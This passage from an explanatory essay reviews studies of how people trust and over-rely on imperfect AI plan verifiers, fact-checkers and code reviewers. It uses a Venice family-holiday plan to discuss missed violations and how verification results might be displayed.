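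False alarms did more harm in the tracking experiment, but misses can be worse when they are harder to correct. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) asked people to deal with 20 emails using an assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Both versions of the assistant were right about ten emails. One missed eight requests and raised two false alarms, while the other missed two requests and raised eight false alarms. The analysis included 325 people.

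People estimated the accuracy of the miss-prone version 13.4 percentage points lower than that of the version with more false alarms, although both were right half the time. They also rated it less acceptable, at 5.12 compared with 5.65 on a seven-point scale. Both effects are moderate, at about 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers had expected people to prefer fewer false alarms.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much work it takes to recover from each kind of error. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but has to enter the meeting's date and time by hand when the system misses a request. In the tracking experiment, by contrast, a false alarm interrupted a demanding task, and checking it meant reading a gauge that was deliberately hard to read.

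If a plan verifier reports "R2 is broken at step 6", a parent can check the dinner step and dismiss a false alarm within seconds. If it reports only that the plan is invalid, the parent has to search the whole plan. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) found that an AI tuned to miss less improved people's accuracy even though it raised more false alarms, because people were good at recognising and rejecting them. This is a reason to prefer a verifier that warns readily when its warnings are specific, as long as too many of them aren't false. Three quarters of the warnings from the judge in PROBE were wrong, and few people would keep investigating them at that rate.

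### Are people especially harsh after one error?

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to be flawless and so give its errors disproportionate weight. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) defines a related idea, algorithm aversion, as distrusting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than human judgement. The term comes from a 2015 study of people who avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

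People often underestimate imperfect systems. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), the AI was right in eight cases out of ten, but participants estimated fewer than six. They also thought they could do better than the AI after seeing its advice. Their accuracy was 64%, compared with the 80% they could have reached by always following the advice.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people react to errors more gradually than "deal breaker" implies. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The last column below shows the bid at which a participant would break even on average if the tool kept failing at the same rate.

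| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Break-even bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Seeing more failures lowered people's bids only slightly. Between the first row and the last, the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents, while the average bid fell by only six cents. People who saw a single failure bid well below the break-even value. They might have judged errors harshly, but they might also have been cautious about losing money or doubted that they could write a good prompt.

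Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because they are more surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that a glaring miss, such as children swimming without flotation devices, is especially damaging to trust, and it may not apply to safety rules because a badly drawn diagram doesn't endanger anyone.

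Everyone in the experiment saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show how much the first failure damages trust. The tool also came with no promise of reliability. Accepting a "hard rule" implies that a verifier will catch every violation, and Lee and colleagues think their participants reacted so strongly because this expectation was broken. That is plausible, but testing it would require showing the same failed check to people with different expectations.

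Kocielnik and colleagues came close to such a test. Before people used the meeting assistant, some saw a gauge showing that it was 50% accurate, some saw examples of its decisions, and some could adjust how readily it highlighted requests. These introductions significantly increased acceptance of the version that missed many requests, but not of the version that raised false alarms.

Control can also make errors easier to accept. *Healthy skepticism in AI* cites research showing that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), these changes let people correct what they see as the algorithm's mistakes and give them a greater sense of control. This fits what happened with VeriPlan, where participants gave up when they couldn't correct a misread rule.

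### How to present the result of a check

One lesson Lee and colleagues draw for designers is to name the broken rules instead of giving the plan a score. The experts found the list of broken hard rules quick to use, and two wanted to see it before the plan itself, as a "sanity check". But five everyday users found the explanations attached to the star ratings wordy, full of jargon or more like opinions, and another five said the explanations had little influence on which plan they chose.

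U-Define doesn't allow a fair comparison between lists and scores, because it used lists only for hard rules and stars only for soft preferences. It didn't test whether people would also dislike stars for hard rules or appreciate a list of unmet preferences. Still, a list has a practical advantage because it shows the user what to fix.

Ten of the 12 VeriPlan participants also wanted the system to suggest fixes. One added that it should warn users about rules too important to relax, such as those protecting someone's safety. For the Venice plan, the system could reasonably suggest a cheaper dinner or a higher budget, but it should never suggest leaving out the flotation devices.

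The same list could show which rules the system has formally checked, as Lee and colleagues also recommend. For the Venice plan, it might look like this:

| Rule | Result | Type of check | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: flotation devices | Broken at step 5 | Formal | Put them on before the swim |
| R2: medication | Broken at step 6 | Formal | Add a dose before dinner |
| R3: at most €400 | Probably broken, estimated total €430 | Language model | Choose a cheaper dinner |
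| Relaxed pace | Mostly met | Language model | – |

Neither study tested a display like this. The meeting-assistant experiment offers indirect evidence for it, since people accepted misses more readily when they knew what to expect. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) also offers indirect evidence. Some participants received help calibrating their trust, and their average trust in an overconfident AI was 4.4, compared with 5.2 among those without help. This difference accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. Trust in a well-calibrated AI hardly differed. However, participants who received help also had less trust in an AI that understated its confidence, so the help may sometimes make people too suspicious.

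A check described as "formal" can still miss a violation, because the system may have mistranslated the rule or the plan. A label such as "proved" could make a miss more damaging if users take it as a guarantee about what they originally wrote.

Lee and colleagues also advise using hard rules sparingly, and only where the system can enforce them reliably. This would avoid some disappointment, but it doesn't suit the experts, whose work consists largely of rules they cannot break, whether or not a system can check them. It would be better to let users decide how strict each rule is and have the system state separately how well it can check that rule. The parents could then keep the €400 limit as a hard rule and know to add up the prices themselves.

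Formal checks also take time, about three minutes each in U-Define, so a 15-minute session allowed five at most. Participants experimented much more when they used only soft preferences, which gave quick feedback. A missed violation adds to the delay because the user has to correct the plan and then wait for another check.

The plans in U-Define's component test had only 16 to 21 steps, few enough for a model checker to search almost instantly, so most of the wait probably came from the language models that translated the plans. Newer models may be faster. A system could also save time by repeating only the checks that a change affects, if the planner leaves the other steps alone. For example, choosing a cheaper museum in Venice changes the total cost, so the system would have to recheck R3 but not R1 or R2.

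## What users do when a missed violation stays hidden

Users who never notice a missed violation have no reason to trust the verifier less. They see a plan marked "valid" and nothing visibly going wrong, so the mistaken approval looks correct and can increase their trust.

Whether that trust is excessive depends on how good the verifier is. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibrated trust matches the system's capabilities, overtrust exceeds them, and distrust falls short of them. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for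 24 hours before it ran aground.

Lee and See also describe trust as having poor resolution if a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Trust has high functional specificity if it varies between the parts of a system, as when a parent relies on a verifier to check the budget but not the medication.

### How hidden misses distort a verifier's record

Suppose a travel agent uses a verifier to check plans for 100 family holidays, and 30 of the plans break a rule. The verifier catches 24 of these, misses six and raises no false alarms. Families notice two of the missed violations and complain, which lowers the agent's trust in the verifier. The other four don't affect that trust, even if they cause harm.

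The agent knows of 26 broken plans, and the verifier caught 24 of them, so its detection rate appears to be 92%. The true rate is 80%. If r is the true detection rate and n is the share of misses that people notice, the apparent rate is:

`r / [r + n(1 − r)]`

| True detection rate | Apparent rate if people notice a third of misses | Apparent rate if they notice a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 91% |
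| 80% | 92% | 98% |
| 95% | 98% | over 99% |

Someone who correctly weighs all the evidence they have will still trust the verifier too much. If people notice only a tenth of the misses, a verifier that catches half the broken plans looks almost as good as one that catches 95%, so they will trust the two almost equally.

People are also more likely to notice some kinds of misses than others. In Venice, the parents will see the overspending on their card statement, but they may never connect a missed dose to the plan. Children who swim without flotation devices usually come back safely, so on most days the plan will seem to have worked despite its most dangerous violation.

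### Plausible plans with something wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people used an assistant that wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 and had no verifier, so the participants were the only check. Each person worked on six tasks, three of which had flawed plans.

Participants were split into four groups: one could edit each plan before it ran, one could approve or correct each action as it happened, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people in the last group. Its trust figures for flawed plans are calculated from the published calibration scores.

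| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Outcome was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | good | 81% | 6% |

Across the two groups that could not edit plans, people trusted the flawed plans and the good ones equally often, about 87% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for.

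The currency task is the clearest case of a hidden failure. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always skipped one. After it carried out the plan, 52% of the people in the table still trusted the result.

The other tasks are less clear. He et al. count any trust in a flawed plan as miscalibrated, but the credit-card plan usually worked despite its flaws, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for Japan was good, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. Checking the plan in advance, by eye or with a verifier, would not have caught that mistake.

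Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could correct actions did so at least once. Still, one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Intervening didn't make people's trust better calibrated. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it also damaged some good plans, and success at setting alarms fell. Correcting actions was more useful for the Japan trip, where success rose from about 5% to 23%. Overall, people who could do both succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who could do neither. Being involved also took more effort and made people less confident.

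These results show how readily people accept a plausible plan that nothing has checked. We can't tell from them how much a "valid" label would add, because trust in the flawed plans was already so high that a label could hardly raise it. A label might still give people a reason to stop looking for errors. The participants also had little at stake because the money was simulated and each good plan or correct result earned them a bonus of only five pence. Parents might read a plan for their own children more carefully.

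### When people learn which plans were wrong

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had 30 people judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Each person used four planners and judged two plans from each. One planner was a classical solver, a search program whose plans were always correct. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were correct. The first GPT-4o planner gave only a plan, the second added an explanation, and the third let people choose a step from which the model would rewrite the plan.

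| Planner | Plans judged correctly | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical solver | 88% | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 88% | no significant difference from GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 69% | 4.45 |

Correctness had by far the largest effect on trust. But with the solver and the plain GPT-4o planner, a message after each judgement told participants whether the plan was right. People whose verifier has missed a violation get no such message. The result therefore shows that people adjust their trust when they are told about a planner's errors, and it is consistent with their not doing so otherwise.

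Explanations significantly improved people's judgements but barely affected their trust. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the explanation included a verdict on whether the plan was correct, and people read it before judging. With the plain planner, they judged before seeing a verdict. The 88% mainly measures how often people accept a correct verdict. Chen and colleagues also prepared the explanations by hand, whereas a real verifier's explanations can be wrong.

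Refinement seemed to raise trust, but people did not judge plans more accurately with it. They judged 69% of the plans correctly with refinement and 76% with the plain planner. Neither the difference in trust nor the difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The trust comparison is also uneven, because people who used the plain planner had just learned about its errors, while those who used refinement saw a rewritten plan instead. Chen and colleagues suspect that people expected a planner that could revise its work to correct itself, and so read the new plan less critically. If so, the same could happen when a planner revises a plan after a verifier's warning.

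### Following a checker that is sometimes wrong

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a plan verifier. The 162 participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, and another had the three most relevant paragraphs. The third had only a written explanation, which the instructions said came from "a different AI" that would check each answer.

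| Help | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Trust in the answering AI (1 to 7) | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | about 74% | 4.1 | 46 s |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | about 81% | 4.3 | 33 s |
| AI checker | 86.5% | about 40% | 5.4 | 25 s |

People with the AI checker missed more than half of the errors, yet they were just as confident in their judgements as people in the other groups. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with the checker accepted nearly all the correct answers. The figures for wrong answers caught are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

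People trusted the checker's explanations no more than other groups trusted the articles or paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than those groups did. Approval by a second system seems to have made the first look more reliable. A plan verifier's approval could likewise raise trust in the planner.

The effect in the experiment is probably larger than it would be with rule checks. The prompt told the checker to justify each answer, so it gave arguments for many wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect. People who saw its explanations had no article to compare them with, whereas the Venice parents can read their own plan. However, the checker did the most damage on answers that were lists or summaries, and a plan is more like those than like a single fact.

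Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of a checker's output mislead people. Their team at Google DeepMind built a fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. Groups averaging 72 people rated a chatbot's sentences, and each group saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of them.

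| What people saw | Correct ratings when the checker was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is calculated from the overall averages. When the checker was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict gave the wrong rating about 55% of the time, compared with 38.5% without help. The screen warned them that the verdict could be incorrect. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate ratings, but people still relied too much on the checker. The search results and quotations helped when the checker was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong.

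Plan verifiers that are right more often than this one was on its hardest cases should do less damage. But the finding about evidence should still apply to them, because it concerns how people use a verdict when they also have evidence they can judge for themselves.

Code review is a better comparison for a verifier that finds some violations and misses others. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs with planted problems. Some reviews started from a list of problems written by GPT-4, which on average included 42% of the planted ones. Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems with or without the list. The list saved no time and didn't make them more confident.

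The developers kept most of GPT-4's comments and, though they still read the code, concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing people an automated review only after they have written their own. A parent who sees that R3 is broken might likewise check the prices and never think about the swim. A current model would probably list more of the problems than GPT-4 did, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a caution against trusting automated reviews too much.

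People sometimes check for themselves. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people had access to an automatic fact-checker, a chatbot, a table of the data and a tool for making charts. Some started with the AI's verdict and confirmed it by hand, some started by hand, and others used both together. They mainly used charts to check the AI's conclusions. Their trust grew when the tools agreed and fell when the AI's outputs were inconsistent.

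This is encouraging, but the participants' whole task was to check facts, and the data was one click away. Parents use a plan verifier to avoid doing that checking themselves. Agreement between tools can also mislead them, because both may make the same mistake.

### Making hidden misses easier to find

Attaching evidence to each rule would let users see how the verifier reached its verdict. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves the whole Venice plan. It doesn't recognise the lagoon swim as a swim, it uses the weak translation of R2 ("after every meal there is eventually a dose"), and it compares each price with €400 instead of adding the prices up. With evidence, its report might look like this:

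| Rule | Verdict | Evidence from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| R1: flotation devices | Obeyed | No swims found |
| R2: medication | Obeyed | Breakfast: dose at step 2. Lunch: dose at step 7. Dinner: dose at step 7 |
| R3: at most €400 | Obeyed | Most expensive step: €120 |

All three verdicts are wrong, and the parents can see why without knowing any logic. They know there is a swim, and they can see that lunch and dinner share a dose and that nobody has calculated a total. If the report gave only the verdicts, they would have to go through the plan to find the same errors.

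None of these studies tested such a report on plans. Jain and colleagues' results suggest showing the evidence first and the verdict only on request, at least for rules about safety. The evidence must also be genuine. Their fact-checker could display only quotations that a program had matched to the source, and a plan verifier could match each quoted step to the plan in the same way. This would stop a model from quoting a medication dose that isn't in the plan, but the model could still leave out a relevant step, such as a swim.

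The report should list any rules the system didn't check, because users may assume that the plan obeys a rule the report doesn't mention. A system can skip a rule because of its strictness setting, because the rule doesn't fit the formal language, or because the rule was left out of a summary. A line such as "R3: not checked" shows users where to look and encourages the rule-by-rule trust that Lee and See call functional specificity. The system can't list a rule that it never recognised as one, so the report should also show the user's original request for comparison.

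Spot checks reveal misses that nobody would otherwise notice. Six of the travel agent's 76 approved plans are broken. If she reads ten at random and recognises every violation in them, she has a 58% chance of finding at least one broken plan. If she reads 20, the chance is 85%. Unlike complaints, a random sample also gives her a fair estimate of how many approved plans are broken. The verifier's developer could do the same across all its users and publish the result.

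Parents with a single plan can instead spot-check the rule whose violation would do the most harm, R1, by looking for every swim themselves before they open the verifier's report. Checking by hand may also get easier with practice. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of unaided ratings rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate on the hardest sentences.
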